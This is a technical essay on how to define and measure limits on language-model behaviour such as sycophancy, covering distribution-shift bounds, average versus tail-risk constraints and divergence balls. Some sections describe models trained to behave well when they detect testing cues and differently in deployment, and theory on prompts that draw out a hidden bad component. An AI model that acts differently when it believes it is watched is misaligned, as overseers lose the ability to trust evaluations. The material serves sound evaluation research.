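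Half of the old rate came from insistent prompts (0.05 × 38% = 1.9%) and half from neutral ones (0.95 × 2% = 1.9%). The bound multiplies both halves by ten, but only the insistent half grows that much, to 19%, while the neutral half shrinks to 1%. A policy at (0.76, 0) has the same old rate of 3.8%, all of it from insistent prompts, and its new rate is 38%, exactly the bound. Without knowing which prompts cause the violations, a developer can't improve on the bound. To guarantee a rate of at most 5% under every shift with C = 10, the developer would need an old rate of at most 0.5%.

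The ratio has to hold for individual prompts, not just for the two classes. The example model agrees in 38% of responses to insistent prompts on average, but it might agree in 76% of responses to half of those prompts and never to the other half. If users sent more prompts from the first half, the rate would rise even if the share of insistent prompts stayed the same. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares 25 rewrites of harmful queries and finds that small changes in wording that keep the meaning can change the probability of a harmful response. A result for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

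The bound is most useful when the old rate is tiny, which is also when it is hardest to measure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate probabilities too small to find by random sampling, partly because a shift in the inputs can make rare outputs much more likely. The best method searches for inputs that produce the output and corrects the estimate for that search, but Wu and Hilton tested it only on small models.

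No finite C covers prompts that never occurred under μ. If such prompts make up a share δ of the new traffic, the best general bound is C m_μ(π) + δ, where C covers only the old prompts. The δ term is needed because the model might violate the limit on every one of the new prompts. For example, if a tenth of users start writing in a language absent from the old distribution, the violation rate could rise by ten percentage points, however well the model did before.

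### Models that behave differently on untested prompts

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this problem as a theorem with three assumptions. First, the evaluator observes the model on only a finite set of interactions. Second, the model's behaviour may depend on cues that tend to accompany testing, such as the prompt's format. Third, two possible models behave identically throughout the test and differently elsewhere. Then no test confined to those interactions can tell the two apart, however many responses the evaluator samples, because every possible set of test results is as likely under one model as under the other.

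The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion. The two models are the same point under a definition whose μ covers only the test prompts. A test on those prompts can still establish whether a model is in that definition's region, but without further assumptions it can't establish whether the model is in a region with another μ.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. If the cues the model receives carry I nats of information about which of the two it is in, the total variation distance between its average behaviour in testing and in deployment is at most √(2I). This bound guarantees a difference of at most 5 percentage points only if I is at most 0.00125 nats.

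Current tests seem to reveal far more information than that. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify whole conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If tests and real use were equally common, a model that could distinguish them this well from the prompt alone would have at least 0.56 nats of information about which one it was in. The bound would then exceed 1, the largest possible total variation, and so rule out nothing. GPT-5.2 labelled simulated deployments as tests at rates much closer to the rate for real conversations, which is a strong argument for using logged prompts.

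Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to print a "refuse" label when the system prompt signalled evaluation and a "comply" label when it signalled deployment. On new user prompts with the original system prompts, the model always chose the intended label. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts but kept their meaning, the model chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and printed no valid label in two thirds of cases. The experiment shows that a model can pass one test perfectly while following a rule that the test doesn't reveal. Because the training taught the rule directly, the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce such a rule.

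Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to mix two policies, "Alice" and "Bob", using 1,500 examples drawn equally from the two. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question preceded by one of two labels. Alice answers correctly under one label and refuses under the other, and Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model began about half of its responses with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob".

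They then used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts that all carried Alice's label, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under Alice's label and fell from 40% to zero under Bob's. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. Training under Bob's label had the opposite effect.

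Their explanation is that training changed the weights in the mixture Σ_i w_i π_i but not the component policies. They prove a version of this for a simplified case in which the components are fixed and gradient ascent adjusts the weights. In that case, the weight of every component whose average reward on the training prompts is below the highest tends to zero. Behaviour on other prompts does not affect which components remain.

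The same thing happened with twenty policies, each of which answered under three of six labels. Training on three labels raised accuracy on those to about 60% and cut it to zero on the others. In a third version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero because no policy in the mixture answered questions from that year. A developer who kept retraining on the latest prompts would have stayed one year behind.

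Barzdukas and colleagues planted these policies by hand, mostly in small models with explicit labels, and don't claim that natural failures look like this. But their experiments show that reinforcement learning can move a model into a region defined on the training prompts and, in the same step, out of the corresponding region on other prompts.

### Conversations

So far μ has been fixed independently of the policy. In a conversation, however, the policy partly determines its own input distribution, because the prompt for each reply includes the model's earlier replies, which also affect what the user writes next.

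Suppose every conversation begins with a neutral question about the false statement. Users leave if the model agrees. If it corrects them, half of them insist once and then leave. The example model receives 49 insistent prompts for every 100 neutral ones and agrees in 13.8% of its responses. A second model has the same agreement rates, 38% on insistent prompts and 2% on neutral ones, but words its corrections so well that only 5% of corrected users insist. It receives 4.9 insistent prompts for every 100 neutral ones and agrees in 3.7% of its responses, which puts it inside the region. Applying the limit only to insistent prompts wouldn't help much, because a model that immediately agreed with every user would never receive an insistent prompt and so could never exceed the limit.

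One response is to let the test adapt to the model. *SPINE* (2026) runs conversations of up to 25 turns and generates each challenge from the model's previous reply. The definition of the behaviour then depends on the simulated user, since a more stubborn one would produce more insistent prompts. *FIGS*, which also simulates users, found that sycophancy rates were stable across three simulators, so this dependence may be small.

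The alternative is to freeze the earlier part of each conversation, as Williams and colleagues do. This fixes μ, but an earlier model wrote the replies in the frozen part. To see how much that mattered, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations whose earlier replies came from GPT-5.2 and on conversations whose earlier replies came from GPT-5.4 itself. If the simulation had otherwise matched production perfectly, the worst predicted rate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Most of their large errors had other causes, mainly differences between the simulated and real environments.

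Those two models are closely related, but small differences can accumulate over long conversations. If one model is up to 1.2 times as likely as another to give each reply, and users react the same way to the same text, a conversation with ten replies can be about 6 times as likely with the first model, and one with 24 replies about 80 times as likely. The C in the transfer bound grows accordingly, so the bound soon becomes useless. Reinforcement learning handles the dependence with occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there.

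### Maps of language models

The distance from a reference model also depends on the prompts. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, compare models by computing the KL divergence between their responses to each prompt and averaging over a reference prompt distribution:

KL_μ(π₁, π₂) = Σ_x μ(x) KL(π₁(·|x), π₂(·|x)).

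The divergence between the example model and the earlier reference model at (0.03, 0.01) is 0.69 nats on insistent prompts and 0.004 on neutral ones. The average is 0.35 nats if the two classes are equally common, and 0.038 if insistent prompts make up 5%. A divergence ball with a radius of 0.1 would exclude the example model in the first case and include it in the second.

Oyama and colleagues mapped 552 public models without having them generate any text. They took a fixed set of prompts with responses from Tulu3, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, and used the log-probability that each model gives each response as that model's coordinates. They then subtracted each model's mean from its coordinates. Half the average squared difference between two models' resulting coordinates approximates the KL divergence above, provided both models are close to the distribution that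 produced the responses. The approximation ranked pairs of models much as direct sampling did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for eight models and 0.83 for 24. Oyama's earlier paper, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025), mapped 1,018 models using passages of text with no prompts, so it compared what the models would write unprompted.

Changing the prompts shifts a model's position in the space of output distributions. Oyama and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, or repeated the prompt, while keeping the responses fixed. Each edit shifted the models systematically, and making both edits produced a shift close to the sum of the two separate shifts, with a median error of about 6%. A model's distance from the reference model therefore has to be measured with the operator's system prompt in place.

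## Must the constraint hold on average, on most prompts or on every prompt?

When insistent prompts make up 5% of the total, the example model agrees in 3.8% of its responses, so it meets a 5% limit on average, but it still agrees with insistent users 38% of the time. A developer could instead require the limit to hold on most prompts, on average across the worst prompts, or on every prompt. Each rule defines a different region, even with the same scorer, threshold and input distribution.

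### Four rules for the same 5%

Let P_π(x) again be the agreement rate on prompt x, c the threshold (here 5%) and α a share of prompts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the example model has an agreement rate of exactly 38% on each insistent prompt and 2% on each neutral one.

An expected-cost constraint limits the average over the input distribution:

Σ_x μ(x) P_π(x) ≤ c.

A chance constraint limits the share of prompts on which the rate is too high:

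Pr_{x∼μ}[P_π(x) > c] ≤ α.

A limit on the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, applies to the average over the worst share α of prompts:

min_t { t + (1/α) Σ_x μ(x) max(P_π(x) − t, 0) } ≤ c.

The best t is the rate that separates the worst share α of prompts from the rest, so the sum includes only the amounts by which the worst prompts' rates exceed t. Finally, an every-prompt constraint requires P_π(x) ≤ c for every x.

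| Rule | What it limits | Example model | Does the model meet it? | Convex region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average rate over all prompts | 3.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Chance constraint | Share of prompts with a rate above 5% | 5% | Only if α is at least 5% | Not in general |
| CVaR, α = 5% | Average rate over the worst 5% of prompts | 38% | No | Yes |
| Every prompt | Highest rate on any prompt | 38% | No | Yes |

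A chance constraint doesn't account for how far the model exceeds the limit on a prompt. With α = 5%, the example model would still meet the constraint if it agreed with insistent users every time, although its average would rise to 6.9%. An average can hide small violations on many prompts. A model that agrees in 6% of its responses to 80% of prompts, and never on the rest, averages 4.8% but breaks the per-prompt limit on that 80%.

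The CVaR rule implies both of the others. If the rate averages at most 5% over the worst 5% of prompts, it also averages at most 5% over all prompts, and no more than 5% of prompts can exceed the limit. CVaR is the ordinary average when α is 100% and approaches the rate on the worst prompt as α shrinks towards 0. It also gives the exact maximum rate after a change in traffic, which the transfer bound gave only roughly. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as likely, the maximum is the average over the worst tenth of prompts, which is 20% for the example model.

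A limit on the average failure rate also limits how many prompts can have a high rate. If the average is at most 5%, then at most 10% of prompts can have a rate of 50% or more, because a larger share would push the average over 5%. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) construct cases where failures come arbitrarily close to this kind of bound.

Each of these rules is separate from how confident we are that a model satisfies it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that a trained model satisfies an expected-cost constraint. Being 95% sure that the average rate across prompts is below 5% differs from having a rate below 5% on 95% of prompts, and a model could satisfy either condition without the other.

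### Why mixing can break a chance constraint

The expected-cost and every-prompt regions are convex because their limits are linear in the response probabilities. The CVaR region is also convex because its constraint is equivalent to a linear limit for each way of choosing the worst share α.

The chance-constrained region usually isn't convex. Suppose α is 1% and two policies each always agree with false statements on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, with no overlap between the two sets of prompts. Both policies meet the constraint. Their equal mixture agrees half the time on 2% of prompts, so it exceeds the limit on twice as many prompts as allowed. A chance constraint depends only on how many prompts exceed the limit, so the lower rate of agreement on each prompt doesn't help. CVaR is no higher for the mixture than for the original policies. With α = 2% it is 50% for all three policies,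 and with α = 1% it is 100% for the two original policies but only 50% for their mixture.

If the two prompts in the earlier unit-square example are equally common, the non-convex set of policies that stay within 5% on at least one of them is a chance-constrained region with α = 50%.

### Good responses that pay for bad ones

With a yes-or-no scorer, a safe response adds zero to the total cost, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. Safe RLHF trains a model to be helpful subject to a limit on average cost, and its learned cost model gives safe responses negative costs. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that this lets very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 is below the limit of 0, although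 the second response is unsafe.

They propose "critical safety" instead, which requires a cost of at most 0 for every response the model can give to every prompt in the dataset. This is much stricter than the every-prompt rule with a 5% threshold. With a yes-or-no scorer, it would admit only policies that never agree with a false statement on those prompts.

To train towards critical safety, Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two costs above become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 counts as a violation. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply the same function after averaging, so the example gives max(−2.5, 0) = 0 and no penalty. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety only in expectation. They chose this because a limit on every response would make training focus on correcting the worst violation, which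 they consider brittle.

Peng and colleagues' results for Llama3.2-3B show the difference. Safe RLHF lowered the model's average cost from 7.51 to −6.92, well below the limit, but the cost model still rated 23% of its responses unsafe. Their own method reached an average of −12.43, with 9% rated unsafe. GPT-4, acting as a separate judge, rated 54% of responses unsafe for Safe RLHF and 31% for their method. So the stricter rule moved the model much closer to the region that the rule defines, but not into it.

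### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to stop fine-tuning from undoing a model's safety training. They take a dataset of prompts paired with safe responses, and measure how much less likely fine-tuning has made each response:

Δ_i = log π₀(y_i|x_i) − log π(y_i|x_i),

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. In place of a limit on the average of Δ_i, they require that Δ_i exceed a threshold τ on at most a share α of the examples. With their settings, τ = 0.1 nats and α = 5%, at least 95% of the safe responses must keep at least 90% of their original probability.

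The tail here is over fixed prompt-response pairs. The constraint doesn't include the model's own responses, and Entesari and Fazlyab leave a version that scores them to future work. Any one listed response has a tiny share of the total probability, so a model could preserve the probability of every listed response and still give harmful ones more often.

The number of violations jumps as the weights change, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. They therefore replace each example's 0 or 1 in the count with max(1 + 10(Δ_i − 0.1), 0), which is never smaller. This simplifies to max(10Δ_i, 0), so training requires the average of max(Δ_i, 0) to be at most 0.005 nats. Setting t = 0 in the CVaR formula shows that the worst 5% of examples then average at most 0.1 nats, so the training condition is at least as strict as a CVaR limit of 0.1 nats. It also defines a convex region in policy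 space, which the original chance constraint may not.

They first trained three models on 5,000 safe pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of responses labelled safe or harmful. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful and half from an ordinary task, and had a classifier score its responses to 700 harmful prompts. When the ordinary task was judging the sentiment of film reviews, the shares of harmful responses were:

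| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept each model about as harmful as it had been, though Llama was already very harmful. It was less effective at the tail. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.90 after ordinary fine-tuning. Two rival methods did better on both measures. With the constraint, Qwen-3.5-4B reached only 27% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 63% without it, but it gave harmful responses to 36% of the harmful prompts rather than 64%.

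These results are good evidence that a constraint on individual examples can preserve safety training even when the model is then trained on a lot of harmful data. They are weaker evidence that a chance constraint is better than a constraint on the average, because the main comparison doesn't test the same method with a limit on average Δ_i.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a comparison between two cost distributions. A cost model grades sampled responses to sampled prompts, which gives each policy a distribution of costs pooled over prompts and responses. Ideally, the trained policy's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every percentile, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. This implies that the trained policy's average cost and its CVaR at every α are also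 no higher than the reference model's.

Pooling scores across prompts discards the information about which prompts produce the failures. With a yes-or-no scorer, the overall agreement rate fully describes the pooled distribution, so requiring dominance only limits the average. The earlier reference model, at (0.03, 0.01), averages 1.1% when insistent prompts make up 5% of the total. A policy at (0.20, 0) averages 1% and passes, although it agrees with insistent users nearly seven times as often. Dominance can be stricter than a limit on the average only when the scorer grades severity, and it then limits severe responses across all prompts together, not the failure rate on any particular kind of prompt.

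The constraint that Chittepu and colleagues actually impose is also looser than dominance. They add up the improvements over all percentiles, ignore the percentiles that got worse, and require the total to reach a minimum κ:

∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at percentile q. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0, 10 and 20 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. A policy whose cost is 0 half the time and 20 half the time has an improvement of 2.5, even though it has doubled the share of the worst responses. A policy whose cost is always 10 has an improvement of 2.5 as well. The equal mixture of these two policies has exactly the reference model's costs and an improvement of 0, so the region isn't convex. True dominance does give a convex region, because it consists of linear limits on the probability of each level of cost.

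Chittepu and colleagues prove that the constraint lowers risk by at least κ if no percentile gets worse, and report that losses typically shrink towards zero during training. They can also weight the percentiles equally, which corresponds to the average, or weight only the highest costs, which corresponds to CVaR.

They tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. The cost model rated 55% of the starting model's responses safe, and 93% after Safe RLHF. The CVaR version reached 97%, and three others that emphasise high costs reached 96%. But equal weights gave 92%, and a version that targets a single percentile gave 88%, with large differences between runs. The benefit seems to come from giving more weight to high costs, not from comparing distributions. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and the reward model rated it less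 helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts absent from training, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the CVaR version's responses in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

Other methods use CVaR. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier method RA-RLHF trains for a single fixed α. The paper's own method trains one model that takes the risk level as an input, so one set of weights gives a different policy at each risk level, as it does at each temperature. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and calibrate an automatic scorer against human judgements to control weighted averages of the model's worst outcomes with high confidence.

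### Limits on the worst moment of a sequence

A constraint on a conversation, or on any other sequence of steps, can limit the peak cost, which is the highest cost at any step. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Lagrangian method, the usual way of training under constraints, can fail here. This method replaces the constraint with a penalty subtracted from the reward, equal to a multiplier ν times the excess cost. When the limit is on expected total cost, the right multiplier normally recovers the best reward that the constraint allows. If even the best multiplier gives a different value, the difference is called a duality gap.

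Their example has an agent that chooses at each step between stopping and continuing. Stopping gives a reward of 4 and has a cost of 0, while continuing gives a reward of 8 and has a cost of 0.5. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. The agent stops with the same probability p at every step, so its expected peak cost is (1 − p)/2. If the limit on that cost is 0.4, p must be at least 0.2, and the highest permitted return is 25.7, at p = 0.2.

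No multiplier leads to that choice. If ν is below 152, the penalised problem favours never stopping, which breaks the limit. If ν is above 152, it favours stopping at once, which earns only 4. At 152 the two are tied, and the penalised problem has a value of 64.8, far above the 25.7 that is really available. (The published proof gives the multiplier as −152, a slip in sign that leaves the two values unchanged.)

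The gap in this example exists because the agent has no memory. An agent with memory can stop with probability 0.2 at the first step and otherwise never stop, which gives an expected peak cost of exactly 0.4 and a return of 64.8. Once it has incurred the cost, continuing can't raise the peak. A language model has the earlier conversation in its prompt, so it could behave the same way and agree with everything after its first lapse, and a limit on the peak alone would not discourage this.

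Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared the Lagrangian method with their own alternative on two tasks, neither involving a language model. At each update, their alternative tries to improve either the reward or the constraint, depending on which is further behind. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the Lagrangian method earned less reward than theirs and still exceeded the peak limit. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, every method stayed within the limit in training, and theirs did better only when they changed the strength of gravity.

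For single responses, the every-prompt rule avoids this problem because it is a collection of linear limits, each of which can have its own multiplier. Critical safety may not avoid it, because the usual guarantee requires a policy that meets the limit with room to spare. Peng and colleagues note that a strict constraint may leave no such policy. In their case, the average of max(C, 0) cannot be below 0.

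### Can some prompt always bring out a rare behaviour?

The first three rules give almost no weight to a prompt that hardly anyone sends. An every-prompt constraint gives it the same weight as any other, even if someone wrote it to break the limit. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, for each model in a large class, at least one such prompt succeeds.

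They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and make three assumptions. First, the model's distribution over text is a mixture αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component, where α may be tiny but isn't zero. Second, the bad component's expected score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt. Third, the two components stay distinguishable. However much text the bad component has already generated, the KL divergence between its distribution for the next sentence and the good component's is on average more than β.

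Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. A prompt of (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences is long enough. In the running example, if the bad component agrees with false statements in at least 80% of its responses to any prompt, then there are prompts that bring the whole model's rate of agreement arbitrarily close to 80% or above it.

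The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is generating the text, so a suitable prompt can shift nearly all the weight to the bad component. The prompt length guaranteed to be sufficient depends on the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to systems that pick the best of several responses and to models with a protective system prompt, which adds to the required prompt length in proportion to its own length.

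Researchers often state the theorem too broadly. *Emergence World* (2026), for example, describes it as a proof that a bounded-length adversarial prompt can elicit any behaviour that has positive probability. A policy that agrees in 2% of its responses to every possible prompt is a counterexample, because no prompt can raise that probability. The mixtures used earlier are also counterexamples, because they toss a coin after the prompt arrives. Wolf and colleagues' mixture tosses the coin before any of the text, including the prompt, so the prompt can reveal the result.

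The theorem still leaves some policies in the every-prompt region, including the one that never agrees and the constant 2% policy. But if "every prompt" means every possible text, a developer can't bring a model into the region by making a persistent bad component rarer. The developer would have to remove the component altogether, or define the region over a limited set of prompts, for instance by capping their length. A model that still has the component can meet the other three rules, as long as the prompts on which it breaks the constraint are rare enough under μ.

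It is less clear how well real models fit the assumptions. Nobody can extract the components from a trained network, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show an undesirable trait and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. Prompting the original chat model with text from the copy changed its behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicts. This supports the general mechanism, but not the strong assumption that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt.

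A related later paper, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), argues that training which reshapes a model's output distribution without removing any outputs may not bring the probability of harmful outputs to zero, even when combined with filters of limited power. In that case the model would fail a limit of 0%, but it could still meet a limit of 5% on every prompt.

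*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) instead assumes that a system stays within a safe set of output distributions on every prompt. If a user wants a distribution outside the set, the KL divergence from that distribution to the system's output is at least the divergence to the closest safe distribution. For example, if the model may agree with a falsehood at most 5% of the time and a user wants it to agree every time, the divergence is at least log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. This divergence is intended, since the limit exists to deny such users what they want. It is a real loss when the scorer wrongly counts a good answer as agreement with a falsehood, because an every-prompt rule then restricts that answer on every prompt where it would have been right.

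## How does the choice of distance decide which models lie in the ball?

A divergence ball contains every policy whose divergence from a reference model is at most a given radius. Suppose the reference model prints a customer's password in one out of a million responses to some prompt. Under some common distances, any model close to the reference prints the password about as rarely, but under others a model within a radius of 1 can print it in most of its responses.

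### Five distances

Fix one prompt, and write π(y) and π_ref(y) for the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response y. The KL divergence from the policy to the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The average is over the policy's own responses, so the policy pays for giving responses that the reference model rarely gives. If it ever gives one that the reference model never gives, the divergence is infinite. It pays little for dropping responses. The KL divergence from the reference to the policy is

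KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ_y π_ref(y) log(π_ref(y)/π(y)).

Here the average is over the reference model's responses, and the penalties are reversed. A policy is infinitely far away if it assigns zero probability to any response the reference model gives. Adding new responses increases the distance only by taking probability away from the reference model's responses.

The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²,

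squares the relative change, so a rare response that becomes thousands of times likelier can dominate the sum. Total variation, ½ Σ_y |π(y) − π_ref(y)|, measures how much probability has moved and takes no account of how rare the responses were. Max divergence is the largest value of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over all responses. It depends only on the worst ratio, however little probability is involved.

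On insistent prompts, the example model agrees in 38% of responses and the reference model used earlier agrees in 3%. If we record only whether each response agrees, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats from the policy to the reference and 0.36 nats in the other direction. The chi-squared divergence is 4.2, the total variation is 0.35 and the max divergence is 2.5 nats. With a radius of 1, the example model is inside both KL balls and outside the chi-squared and max-divergence balls.

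### Why two outcomes are enough

A real model has far too many possible responses to search the whole ball for the policy most likely to print the password. Instead, we can divide the responses into those that print it and those that don't. This is enough because, by the data processing inequality, applying the same function, such as a scorer, to the outputs of two distributions can't increase the divergence between them.

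The proof is short for the KL, chi-squared and total variation distances, which are all f-divergences. An f-divergence has the form Σ_y π_ref(y) f(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) is the probability ratio and f is convex with f(1) = 0. f(u) is u log u for KL from the policy, −log u for KL from the reference, (u − 1)² for chi-squared and ½|u − 1| for total variation.

Let p be the reference model's probability of the event and a the policy's. Within the event, the ratios u(y) may vary, but their average, weighted by π_ref, is a/p. Outside the event it is (1 − a)/(1 − p). Replacing the ratios in a group by their average can't raise the average of a convex function, so

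D_f(π, π_ref) ≥ p f(a/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

Max divergence satisfies the same inequality because the average ratio in a group can't exceed the largest.

So if the two-outcome divergence exceeds the radius, the policy is outside the ball. The ball extends all the way to this limit. Multiplying the reference model's probability for every response in the event by a/p, and for every other response by (1 − a)/(1 − p), gives a policy whose probability ratio to the reference model is constant within each group, so its full divergence equals the two-outcome one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *BandPO* that, for f-divergences, the extreme policy must have this form when the event is a single token. Vijayavallabh (2026) uses the same rescaling in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* for arbitrary events and for the Rényi divergences, a family that runs from KL to max divergence.

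The inequality also gives the least distance a model must move to reach a desired rate. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply it to models learning to solve mathematical problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. To go from solving a problem in one of 16 attempts to solving it in half, a model must move at least 0.73 nats, measured by KL from the new policy to the old one. If it starts at one in 64, the minimum is 1.39 nats.

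### How far can a one-in-a-million event rise?

In the password example, p = 0.000001. For each distance, we set the two-outcome divergence equal to the radius and solve for the largest a.

For KL from the policy, the equation is a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) = 1. Since log(1/p) is 13.8, this is approximately 13.8a − H(a) = 1, where H(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a). At a = 0.095, the first term is 1.31 and H(a) is 0.31, so a is about 9.5%.

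For KL from the reference, the equation is p log(p/a) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) = 1. The first term is negligible, which leaves −log(1 − a) = 1, so a = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

For chi-squared, the two terms combine into (a − p)²/(p(1 − p)) = 1, so the largest a is p + √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.1%. For max divergence, a/p can be at most e, so a is at most 2.7 in a million. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a radius of 1 would admit every policy. With a radius of 0.01, the condition is |a − p| ≤ 0.01, so a can be at most about 1%.

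The table also gives the results for an event a thousand times rarer, and the highest probability a response can have under the reference model if some policy in the ball gives it probability zero. The last column uses the same formulas with a = 0.

| Distance | Radius | Highest rate if the reference's is one in a million | Highest rate if it is one in a billion | Commonest response the policy can drop |
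|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from reference to policy | 1 nat | 63% | 63% | None |
| KL from policy to reference | 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% | 63% |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% | 50% |
| Max divergence | 1 nat | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a billion | 63% |

A radius of 1 doesn't allow the same amount of change in each row, so a developer could tighten the loose rows by choosing smaller radii. The more important difference is how the limit changes as the event becomes rarer. With max divergence the limit falls in proportion to p, with chi-squared in proportion to the square root of p, and with KL from the policy only about as fast as 1/log(1/p). The other two limits hardly change, so whatever the radius, a sufficiently rare event can become enormously more likely.

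The max-divergence ball is inside the KL ball (from the policy) with the same radius, because an average log-ratio can't exceed the largest one. The chi-squared ball with radius 1 is also inside the KL ball with radius 1. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √(KL/2), whichever direction of KL is used. To guarantee that no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point, a KL limit therefore has to be as small as 0.0002 nats. All five balls are convex, so any mixture of policies from one ball is also in that ball.

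Vijayavallabh shows that for every Rényi order, from KL to max divergence, the ball contains a policy that always produces a given event exactly when the radius is at least the event's surprisal. An event with probability e^(−S) under the reference model has surprisal S, which is 13.8 nats for the password. Below this threshold, the choice of order matters a great deal. At a radius of 6.9 nats, half the surprisal, the KL ball allows the password in up to 55% of responses, while the max-divergence ball allows it in at most one in a thousand.

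### When a rare response should become common

Whether a distance should restrain rare responses depends on what those responses are. In training on mathematical problems, the rare response may be the correct solution, which the developer wants to make common. PPO, a widely used training method, limits the ratio between a token's probabilities under successive versions of a policy, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Li and colleagues point out that a token's probability can then rise from 0.08 to at most 0.096. A KL ball with a radius of 0.05 nats would let it rise to 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the direction of KL.

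Several papers on training report the same problem with ratio limits. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that these limits restrict updates to low-probability tokens too much, which slows learning. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that they can also be too loose for common tokens. A ratio of 1.2 raises a token's probability from 80% to 96%, a shift of 16 percentage points, but raises a probability of 0.1% only to 0.12%.

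Li and colleagues replaced the fixed limits with the two roots of the two-outcome equation, so that the permitted ratio depends on the token's probability. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters. On a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, average accuracy across three sets of competition problems was 17.6% with fixed symmetric limits, 20.5% with a raised upper limit and 22.0% with a KL ball of radius 0.05. A smaller or larger radius gave about 20.3%. The gain over the raised limit is modest, but rare tokens almost never hit the new limit, as the formula predicts. For the password, a developer would want rare tokens to be tightly limited, so a fixed limit on the ratio would work better.

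### Averaging over prompts and adding up tokens

So far the radius has applied to a single prompt. In practice, developers often limit the average KL over an input distribution. An average of 0.01 nats can mean a divergence of 1 nat on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, in which case the password could appear in 9.5% of responses to that 1%. The policy could also concentrate all of its divergence on about one prompt in 1,400 and print the password every time on those prompts.

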